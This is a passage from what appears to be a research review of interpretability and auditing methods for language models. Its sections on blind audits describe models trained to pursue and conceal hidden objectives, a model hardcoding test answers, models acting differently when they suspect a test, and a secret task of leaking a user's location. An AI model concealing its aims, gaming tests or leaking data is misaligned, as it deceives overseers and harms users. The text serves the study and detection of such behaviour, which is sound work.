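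The one-dimensional edit is the most promising of the 37 because it raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language by 1.6 points. Punglia and colleagues chose it using the same 250 problems they used to evaluate it, so they say the gain still needs to be confirmed on new problems.

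## Auditing a model whose hidden objective is not known in advance

The experiments in the previous section all began with a named concept, such as a reckless persona or the language of a mathematics problem. An auditor who receives a new model may have no such starting point. The model could have picked up an aim in training that its developers never intended, and it might conceal that aim when questioned. Finding an unknown aim is a different problem from testing for a particular one, because the auditor can only test for an aim that someone has already thought of.

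### The blind audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. The teams did not know the objective or how the model had acquired it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two stages of the training. In the first, the model learned from text that included made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as avoiding telling users to see a doctor. The second stage taught the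 model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

It is easy to notice that the model adds chocolate to recipes, but by itself this looks like a harmless quirk. It is harder to work out why the model does this and also avoids mentioning doctors.

The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. Direct questions could bring out the model's odd habits, but it had learned not to disclose the reason for them. One way around this is to have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. As Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues explain in *AuditBench* (2026), this may reveal knowledge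 that the model hides when it answers as the assistant.

Four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered, especially since the fourth lacked both the weights and the data. Later repeats with AI agents as auditors separate these factors better. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues found that an agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the made-up documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE was mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

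They repeated the audit in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and an SAE trained only on general data. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate with any combination of tools. It had entries for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. Searching the pretraining text worked much better, because agents that entered "reward model" found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they expected the problem to come from that data and spent most of their time searching it.

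The agents could also succeed without any training data if they had a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models, one that writes a short description of an activation and one that reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to reduce the reconstruction error, so the method needs no labels or list of features. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found this behavior described in the NLA's output as a known reward-model bias.

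This result has some caveats. The researchers started the NLA from a copy of the audited model, so it could draw on what that model had learned from the Oxford documents. NLA descriptions also often contain false details. Finally, the researchers added a grading rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules undervalued. That seems fair, but it favours tools like the NLA.

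### Running DAS on the same model

The table shows what one of the teams with access to the model's weights would have needed to use DAS, and when the team could have got it.

| What DAS needs | At the start of the audit | Once the team suspects that the model is pleasing its raters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Available | Available |
| A named variable in an algorithm | Missing | "Raters favour this feature of the answer" |
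| Inputs that differ in the variable | Missing | Prompts that state opposite preferences |
| The answer expected after a swap | Missing | The recipe gains or loses chocolate |
| A layer and position | Unknown, but the team can try them all | Still unknown, though other tools may narrow the search |

The three missing items depend on one another. Training can't begin because choosing the inputs requires a variable and defining the target answer requires an algorithm.

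Suppose the team correctly suspects that the model's hidden objective is to please its raters. If the model has this objective on every input, the objective can't serve as the variable to test. A subspace that encodes it would hold the same values for the base and source inputs, so swapping them would change nothing. The team instead needs a variable that differs between inputs and through which the objective affects the model's output, such as whether raters favour a particular feature.

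An auditor could write a base prompt that asks for an omelette recipe and state in it that raters dislike chocolate in recipes. The source prompt would be the same request with a statement that raters like chocolate in recipes. If the model follows these statements, its recipe for the base prompt should contain no chocolate, and swapping in the variable's value from the source prompt should add some.

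However, a subspace that only encodes "add chocolate" would also pass this test. A better source prompt is a medical question with a statement that raters like answers that don't mention doctors. The variable in the proposed algorithm is still true for this prompt, because raters favour the feature in question, so swapping its value into the recipe prompt should again make the model add chocolate. A subspace for chocolate alone would fail, since the medical prompt contains nothing about chocolate. The equality task used a similar test to separate a relation from the identities of the objects. Here, the test gives direct evidence on whether a single aim connects the habits.

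A good score would still leave some doubt, because any obedient model might treat a statement about raters as an instruction. The team would have to run the same search on a copy from before the suspicious training and check that the subspace is active in ordinary prompts that don't mention raters. A bad score would also be weak evidence, because they might have searched the wrong layer. For example, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA just before the middle of the model, the NLA's descriptions mentioned reward models. Two-thirds of the way through, they often named individual habits but not reward models.

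Instead of starting with a suspected aim, the team could test a long list of possible aims, but it could find the hidden aim only if it were on the list. If each search took as long as the one for the colour task in Gemma, testing 1,000 aims would take about a year, or about 17 days if the team used PLOT to choose the layer each time. Someone, or another model, would also have to write an algorithm and suitable prompts for every aim.

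### Dictionaries for unknown concepts

A well-known argument for SAEs is based on the auditor not knowing which variable to look for. Simpler methods have beaten SAEs in several large comparisons, but *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) points out that these comparisons all gave the method a concept to work with. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE entries did no better than those that used the original activations. In another, prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at making a model mention a chosen topic.

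The result for classifiers is expected, because an SAE computes its entries from the activation and can't add information to it. A researcher who has labels loses nothing by starting from the activation. But Peng and colleagues argue that this result has little bearing on tasks whose answer is a concept, such as finding what makes people click on a news headline. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts without anyone naming them first, and the researcher can then check which ones predict clicks. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it as the answer beforehand, so "surprise" counts even though everyone knows what surprise is.

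They conclude that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. The argument is right about what DAS can't do, and it fits the results on *MIB*, where DAS usually beat SAE entries at isolating a named variable. It is less convincing about audits. SAEs should have an advantage in the hidden-objective audit, but in the 2026 repeat, the SAE trained on general data revealed the model's habits but not the aim behind them.

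*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It planted three hidden objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The method subtracts the part of each activation that a dictionary from a reference group of models can explain, then trains an SAE on the rest. In all six runs, the top-ranked entry was one for the planted objective. In the dessert case, the texts that most strongly activated this entry named the product.

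But the ranking compared text that showed the objective with control text that didn't. This requires knowing which prompts bring the objective out, so an auditor can do it only after noticing some strange behaviour, even if they can't yet explain it. Promoting the dessert is also an easier objective to find than doing what reward models rate highly, because the model has to name the dessert.

### Hypotheses from outputs and self-reports

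An auditor can also get a hypothesis without a dictionary or an NLA. The agents that searched for "reward model" needed only the training text. Other agents can work from the model's answers. An agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to show various hidden behaviours, one of which was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Auditing agents rarely discovered this behaviour by chatting with the model, and none of the tools for examining its internals helped. But when the agents had the model write the user's messages, it generated some from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agents then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour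 in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method.

It may also be possible to train a model to report its own aims. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the assistant gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked. None of the exchanges involved secret aims.

They then gave the model long tasks with a second objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside email address while organising a day trip, and told it to keep this objective confidential. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of real objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were true. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98. The original model scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective.

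It is easier for a model to admit that it has a secret objective than to describe it. Li and colleagues split each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of ten interrogations. On average, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking open ones worked better than asking directly for the secret.

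Even one detail out of three could be enough for an auditor to start designing tests. The main limitation is that these objectives were written in the prompt, where the model could read them. A model might not be able to describe an aim it acquired in training. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a specific trigger, may be unable to state the trigger. But the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained often admitted to their planted behaviours until further training taught them not to, so models can describe at least some behaviours learned in training.

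Self-reports can also be false. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models along an "honesty" direction, the models often reported problems they didn't have. Auditing agents with this tool followed the false leads and identified the planted behaviour in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% for agents using ordinary conversation.

An accurate self-report also does not prove that a model can observe its own workings. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved substantially, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted their behaviour equally well, so the original models may have learned only how such models tend to behave. Their reports would still give an auditor useful hypotheses, as long as the auditor tests them in another way.

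### How much internal tools add

Sheshadri and colleagues made the broadest comparison of auditing tools. They tested the tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, the agent could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

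The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools all used a second model to write many varied prompts, and reached 51.6% to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. These tools raised the average success rate for that group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for models with the stronger training against confessing.

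SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model, though they helped a lot with one model that was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. An agent without extra tools noticed this scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8, after seeing entries about AI governance and criticism of government. The SAE wasn't necessary, however, because the agent succeeded in 15 runs with either of two prompting tools.

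In another case, the agents didn't use the right hint from the SAE. The model was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases into its code. The SAE output included entries about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than generating the right one.

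Karvonen and colleagues think checking an explanation is often harder than coming up with one. They looked at four published cases where researchers used NLAs to explain strange behaviour. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

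Karvonen's auditing models started with a description of one clear behaviour, whereas Sheshadri's auditing agents first had to notice the behaviour. An aim that connects dozens of behaviours is probably also harder to guess than the cause of a single mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's internals help with this checking. They collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary prompts and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function's range in 26 of 30 answers when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Another model predicted which edits would change the behaviour, with or without help from an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three tools improved the predictions.

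The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never said that the first caused the second. An NLA's output stated this explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Interchange interventions are designed to supply such causal evidence, but Karvonen and colleagues excluded them because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment whose result the tools were supposed to predict. So neither their study nor that of Sheshadri and colleagues measures what DAS would add to an audit.

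In many cases the swap might add little, because an auditor who has pairs of prompts that differ in the suspected cause can just compare the model's answers. The swap is more useful when the auditor wants to know where the model represents the cause, or when editing the prompt would change too many other things.

Such cases may become more common. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of decomposing models completely and towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. This includes monitoring activations for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of past incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. After an incident, investigators know what the model did, so they can propose causes and build prompts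 to test them.

A model that behaves well because it suspects a test is harder to audit. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. It never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the NLA's descriptions suggested that it considered the scenario artificial. The auditor has a variable, "this is a test", and can create pairs by rewriting test prompts to look more realistic. But the auditor doesn't know what answer to expect after a swap, because the investigation is meant to find out what the model would do if it thought the situation was real.

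One possible solution is to fit the subspace on a different question. The auditor could ask the model whether a prompt comes from a test, use DAS to find the subspace that changes its reply, and then swap that subspace in the blackmail scenario to see how the model's behavior changes. This would depend on the model answering the first question honestly and using the same subspace when nobody asks. The auditor would have to check the second assumption separately.

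## Finding subspaces with fewer labels or none

The teams auditing the model with a hidden objective could not have started with DAS, because it requires a named variable and they did not know which one to look for. Some newer methods require less information at the start. Neighbour distance minimisation and subspace-aware SAEs find subspaces from activations alone, so people only have to interpret each subspace afterwards. Programmable Semantic Interventions still require a named variable, but not an algorithm or correct answers.

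### Splitting a layer into independent parts

Many facts about a text are mutually exclusive. If the previous word is "the", it can't also be "dog", and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn treat each set of alternatives as the possible values of one variable, and they expect a network to represent each variable in its own subspace.

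Huang and Hahn start from superposition, where a network stores more features than a space has dimensions by using directions that aren't perpendicular. Features that never occur together can share dimensions safely, but features that often occur together interfere unless their directions are perpendicular. Huang and Hahn checked this in a toy network that had to represent 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. After training, every feature in one group was perpendicular to every feature in the other, and each group filled five dimensions. The separation weakened when each group was inactive 75% of the time, since features from different groups were then rarely active together.

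Nobody knows the features of a real network in advance, so neighbour distance minimisation uses only activations. It learns an orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and cuts the rotated coordinates into $S$ blocks. Training then reduces the distance from each of $N$ activations to its nearest neighbour within each block:

$$\min_{R}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \min_{m\neq n}\ \big\lVert \hat h_n^{(s)}-\hat h_m^{(s)}\big\rVert \qquad \text{with } R^\top R = I$$

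Here $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the $n$-th rotated activation that falls in block $s$.

A small example shows why close neighbours are a sign of a good split. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each carrying an independent variable with ten equally spaced values. Among 30 random activations, about 95% share their first coordinate with at least one other, so their nearest neighbour along that coordinate is at distance zero. If we rotate the axes by an arbitrary angle, each new coordinate mixes both variables and can take 100 values. Only about 25% of the activations then have an exact match, and the average distance to the nearest neighbour increases.

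Information theory gives another justification. Distances to nearest neighbours can be used to estimate entropy, which measures how spread out a variable's values are. The total correlation between the blocks $X_1, \dots, X_S$ is

$$C = \sum_{s=1}^{S} H(X_s) - H(X_1,\dots,X_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy. A rotation leaves the joint entropy on the right unchanged, so lowering the entropy of the separate blocks makes them more independent. The argument is only approximate, because the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of each distance and the training loss uses the distance itself.

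Huang and Hahn also need to determine the number of blocks. For GPT-2 Small, they start with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. At intervals they estimate how much information each pair of blocks shares, adjust the estimate for the pair's size, and merge the pairs above a threshold. They stop when no pair exceeds the threshold. This left 11 to 13 subspaces in each of the four layers they studied.

### Tests against known circuits

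Huang and Hahn used circuits that other researchers had already worked out to test whether these subspaces match variables that GPT-2 uses. Four of their five tests come from the name task and change the previous word, the subject's position (at two layers) or the subject's name. The fifth changes the starting year and uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32.

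In each test, they swapped one subspace at a time and recorded the effect on the output. If a single subspace carries the variable, swapping it should produce nearly all of the effect. In the year test, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5.4 points.

They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 when one subspace accounts for the whole effect. Their subspaces averaged 0.71 over the five tests, including versions adjusted for the size and variance of each subspace. Subspaces built from clusters of SAE entries reached 0.56, principal components at most 0.38, and blocks of neurons 0.21. The weakest results were for the subject's name and position at layer 8.

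The learning used no labels, but Huang and Hahn did use them to choose the settings. They tried 24 combinations and reported the one that did best on these same tests. The combinations scored between 0.52 and 0.71, and the worst scored below the best split based on SAE entries. Someone studying a model without known circuits couldn't choose settings this way.

People also have to interpret the subspaces. Huang and Hahn did this by collecting inputs whose activations point in nearly the same direction within a subspace and looking for what those inputs have in common. In layer 4, they found subspaces for the previous word, the position in the text, the topic and repeated words, as well as five for the current word and its immediate surroundings. They could not explain the other two subspaces in that layer, or four of the thirteen in layer 9.

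A subspace can matter even when it is hard to interpret. In one layer-8 subspace, almost all activations point the same way, so a reader learns very little from them. But swapping that subspace had by far the largest effect in the test of the subject's position at that layer. An investigator who didn't already know the circuit might have dismissed the subspace as meaningless.

### Context and memory in larger models

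Huang and Hahn also split one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. They had no detailed circuits for these models, so they used a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory, much like the one Minder and colleagues studied with a supervised direction. The prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asks for the field of the prize. The model can answer "Literature" from the prompt or "Physics" from memory.

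One kind of source input replaces both mentions of Planck with an invented name of the same length, so the model has no stored facts about the person. Another replaces only the first mention, so the false statement is no longer about the person in the question. Without any swap, Qwen gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Swapping in one 256-dimensional subspace from the first kind of source raised this to 100%, while swapping in the same subspace from the second kind changed nothing. A different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the prompt. When a subspace from a random split or from principal components affected either recall or use of the prompt, it tended to affect the other too.

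The two routes therefore seem to depend on different parts of the layer. However, Huang and Hahn caution that these subspaces may not contain the competing answers. They could contain information that helps the model retrieve an answer, such as the person's name or the fact that it appears twice. The researchers again chose the best of several settings.

This is the closest the experiments come to a safety-relevant concept, since Huang and Hahn did not look for a hidden aim or for awareness of being tested. The method might also miss such a variable, because its search starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, and Huang and Hahn expect variables with few values, such as sentiment, to occupy much smaller subspaces. "This is a test" has only two values, true and false. The method may also merge concepts that usually occur together, so they did not try to separate a city's country from its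 continent.

### Why an SAE splits one concept into many entries

An SAE also needs no labels, but it often spreads one concept over many entries, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, Mistral 7B represents the names of the months in a ring, and 77 entries of an ordinary SAE respond to them (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*).

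The geometry explains part of this. Suppose a concept fills a circle and the SAE may use only one entry for it at a time. An entry can reconstruct only the points on its own line through the origin. To reconstruct every point with an error of at most 10% of the radius, we need 16 evenly spaced lines, and for an error of 1% we need 158. If two entries can be active together, two perpendicular ones reconstruct the whole circle exactly. For a concept that needs $d$ dimensions, with at most $k < d$ entries active, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of entries is at least

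$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the size of the activation, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $C$ doesn't depend on either.

Splitting can also lower an SAE's training loss when the SAE has enough entries for a full set of directions. Many SAEs have a penalty on the sum of their coefficients. With two perpendicular entries, the point (3, 3) needs coefficients of 3 and 3, which sum to 6. An extra entry along the diagonal reconstructs the same point with one coefficient of about 4.24. A third entry can therefore lower the penalty even though two entries already span the plane. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for activations spread evenly over a sphere, assuming the best possible coefficients for each input. The proof doesn't cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of entries active instead of penalising the sum.

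### Groups in place of single directions

Their alternative, the subspace-aware SAE, replaces each entry with a group of directions. For group $k$, an encoder $E_k$ turns the activation into a few coordinates and a decoder $D_k$ turns these back into a vector. Only the $s$ groups with the longest coordinate vectors stay active. Inside an active group, all the coordinates are free, so using several of them costs nothing extra. Training minimises

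$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\lVert h_i-\sum_{k\in T_s(h_i)} D_kE_k h_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{k}\lVert D_kE_k\rVert_*$$

where $T_s(h_i)$ is the set of active groups for activation $h_i$. The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. On artificial data it did so only partly. Groups matched to one-dimensional features still used about 4.2 dimensions on average, compared with 7.1 without the penalty.

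For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. They compared these groups with three kinds of ordinary SAE that had the same number of directions and the same number of active coordinates. The table gives the best result among the three ordinary SAEs on each measure, in percent.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | Subspace-aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
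| Next-word prediction preserved | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Absorption, first letters of words (lower is better) | 21.7 | 11.3 |
| Absorption, families of concepts (lower is better) | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| Identifying the member of a family | 68.9 | 86.2 |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 88.4 | 83.2 |

Absorption occurs when the main entries for a concept activate weakly or not at all on some inputs, and other entries represent it there. For example, a weekday entry might not activate on "Tuesday" because another entry represents that word. The test of concept families scored each group of six directions as one unit but each ordinary entry separately, which may explain some of the improvement. With two directions per group, absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the rate for the best ordinary SAE.

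Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday a text mentions, is a fairer comparison because every method could use at most six directions. The groups did much better on this task, so they keep related values together in a usable form. However, their reconstruction is slightly worse, and their activity is harder to describe in one sentence.

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether the groups affect what Mistral 7B writes. After "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", the next word is normally a weekday. Removing the weekday group's subspace from the activation at "Monday" cut the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%, while removing control subspaces barely changed it. In contexts where a weekday was unlikely, adding a vector from the group raised that total from 5.0% to 80.1%. But they measured the total for all weekdays, so the results don't show that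 the group controls which day the model names. An interchange intervention that replaced Monday with Thursday would test this better.

### Does this bring back a global dictionary?

In most respects, the 4,096 groups work like an ordinary feature dictionary. They form a single list meant to reconstruct every activation in the layer, and they leave some reconstruction error. They include 24,576 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions can't all be independent. Unlike in an ordinary dictionary, the units are subspaces, and the directions inside each one don't need separate meanings.

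Grouping entries could make the list more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable SAE entries from different training runs spanned much the same subspace, so a group's span might stay much the same after retraining even if its individual directions change. To confirm this, researchers would have to train the grouped version several times and compare the subspaces.

Neighbour distance minimisation also describes the whole layer, but with about a dozen perpendicular subspaces that together keep all its information. Both methods assume that one division of the layer suits every computation that uses it. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model computes with need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations. Using subspaces instead of single directions removes the separate assumption that features are one-dimensional, but doesn't answer this objection.

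A person must also still do much of the interpretation. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the weekday and month groups for steering using 150 labelled examples of each name and 20,000 other words. They say finding meaningful coordinates inside a group often takes manual inspection. Their concepts include calendar terms, countries, colours and animals, and are not safety-relevant.

### Declaring the answers instead of the algorithm

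Once a researcher can name a variable, the remaining problem is to find its subspace with less preparation. DAS runs a high-level causal model to get the right answer after each swap, but the training loss uses only that answer. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis therefore require only a list of possible answers for each prompt and a rule for how a swap should change the network's preferences among them.

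Take a multiple-choice question that says coconuts are brown and asks for their colour. The options have the labels X, C, P and A, and "brown" is second. For the variable "position of the right option", the list of answers is simply (X, C, P, A). Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. These add up to 0.85, and dividing by that total gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which Muratore and Mathis call the model's reading. In general, for answers $o_1, \dots, o_k$ to a prompt $x$,

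$$q_i(x)=\frac{p(o_i\mid x)}{\sum_j p(o_j\mid x)}$$

Suppose a source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and the model prefers the fourth option. The base should take over the source's reading, so after the swap the model should prefer the fourth label in the coconut question, which is A. Matching probabilities by position in the list rather than by word avoids the problem that Concept DAS had with this variable.

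The method then learns a subspace much as DAS does, by reducing the difference between the swapped run's reading and the reading the rule requires. The source and base can be paired at random. For facts about cities, the rule includes the condition that the base should keep its own reading if the prompt is about another attribute.

The table compares the method with the published DAS results on *MIB*. It gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers.

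| Variable | Gemma, declared answers | Gemma, DAS | Llama, declared answers | Llama, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, colour questions | 94 | 95 | 98 | 94 |
| Answer position, colour questions | 76 | 77 | 80 | 77 |
| Answer letter, science questions | 95 | 88 | 97 | 88 |
| Answer position, science questions | 71 | 76 | 80 | 74 |
| Carried digit, addition | 38 | 31 | 52 | 54 |
| Continent of a city | 68 | 75 | 64 | 75 |
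| Country of a city | 54 | 57 | 54 | 58 |
| Language of a city | 59 | 62 | 60 | 63 |

The leads over DAS are partly due to longer training on more prompts. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same amount of training on one variable, the position in Gemma's colour questions, DAS scored 91.7% and their standard version 90.2%. On the city facts, their subspaces are hardly better than random ones, which score 62% for continents in Llama. The targets come from the model's predictions, which were often spread over many entries on the long list of countries, continents and languages.

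### Following the model's wrong answers

Targets taken from the model are more useful than correct answers for studying what it computes when it is wrong, because correct answers describe the task rather than the model. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on Gemma's own readings for 2,241 science questions, about a fifth of which it got wrong, and another on the correct answers. They then swapped the values in each subspace between new questions. When the model had got the source question wrong, the swap transferred its wrong choice in 85.9% of cases with the subspace trained on Gemma's readings and 72.1% with the one trained on correct answers.

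The main benchmark runs did use correct answers to leave out training prompts that the model got wrong. Including those prompts lowered the score for position in the colour questions by only 0.9 points in Gemma and 1.8 in Qwen.

Another test relabelled the options with digits. When the source question had digits and the base had letters, the swap changed the model's answer on the base to the option in the source answer's position in 92–96% of cases. When the base had digits, the swap worked in fewer than half of cases, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. The model must therefore also use information outside this subspace when it answers with digits. Subspaces from DAS behaved similarly, so a high score on one format doesn't mean that either method has found all the information the model uses to answer.

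### Requesting an answer without a source input

Because the researcher has fixed the list of answers, it is also possible to ask for a particular reading directly. Muratore and Mathis train a matrix $G$ together with the subspace. It turns the gap between the requested reading $q^*$ and the current one into an edit:

$$h' = h_b + A^\top G\,\big[\ell(q^*)-\ell(q(b))\big]$$

The rows of $A$ span the subspace, and $\ell$ converts probabilities into log-odds. They also cap the size of the edit.

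In the colour questions, a request might be to answer as though the third option were right. Gemma gave the requested answer for 94.8% of held-out requests. The same kind of edit succeeded 81.7% of the time in a fixed DAS subspace and 34.2% in a random one. Training the subspace and $G$ together accounts for part of the gain over DAS, though it slightly lowers IIA. With the carried digit, where chance is 50%, the method succeeded on 63.7% of requests, compared with 50.8% for swaps from real prompts.

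Writing the list of answers can be hard. For the carried digit in 47 + 28, the researcher has to solve the problem first to know that the answers are 75 with the carry and 65 without it. For a more abstract variable, there may be no short list that covers most of what the model would output. The researcher also has to choose the prompts, layer, position and number of dimensions.

Muratore and Mathis did not study a safety-relevant concept. Their method would suit an auditor who asks a model whether a prompt comes from a test, because the auditor could specify "yes" and "no" as the possible answers without knowing which is right for each prompt. The method would still rely on the model answering honestly.

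### Structure in the data or in the computation

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raises a more general objection, that methods which learn only from activations may find features of the activations instead of features the model uses. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. The curve will still be present in the activations, so such a method may report it as important even though the network doesn't use it.

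Computation can also leave such by-products. The post describes a layer of ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$. Later layers use only the one direction that gives $x^2$, not the other nine dimensions. The ten activations alone don't show which direction that is, so we have to look at the weights that read from it.

The post also mentions SAEs that merge colour and shape into entries such as "blue square". Neighbour distance minimisation should do better here if colour and shape are independent in the data. But suppose 90% of squares are blue and 90% of circles are red, with equal numbers of each shape. Knowing the shape then gives about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to know the colour, so the method might merge the two, even though the network's weights could be the same as when colour and shape are independent.

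One reader replied that the activations alone should be enough to reveal that a space divides into separate parts. The answer was that this doesn't show whether the model uses the division. When the reader also said the post contained no decisive argument against the approach, the response was, "I agree that it is not a knockdown argument." In another exchange, a reader suggested solving the $x^2$ problem with transcoders, which learn to imitate a layer's output from its input. The reply was that this concedes the point, because a transcoder uses information about the computation.

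Another argument in the forum debate is that studying only the weights isn't enough either. Even if we know exactly how a classifier separates A from B, we can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. On this view, we need activations on real inputs to connect the computation to things we care about.

The experiments with GPT-2 suggest that the subspaces reflect both the text and the model. When Huang and Hahn collected activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, instead of the more varied MiniPile, the best average Gini coefficient fell from 0.71 to 0.61. The model was the same, so the split depends on the choice of text. But swapping the subspaces changed the output in ways that matched known circuits, which structure in the text alone wouldn't explain.

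Some of the readable subspaces are weak evidence about what GPT-2 has learned. The model adds a vector for the current word and one for its position before the first layer, so even an untrained copy would contain information about both. A subspace for the previous word is more informative, because attention heads have to move that information from one position to the next. Running the same search on an untrained copy would help show which subspaces depend on training.

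The objection applies less to Programmable Semantic Interventions because they train on the model's outputs, but they can still find a subspace that changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge this and add that more than one subspace may satisfy the same rule. Evidence from the weights would help with both problems. Huang and Hahn propose using the weights to trace which subspaces each attention head reads from and writes to, but leave this to future work.
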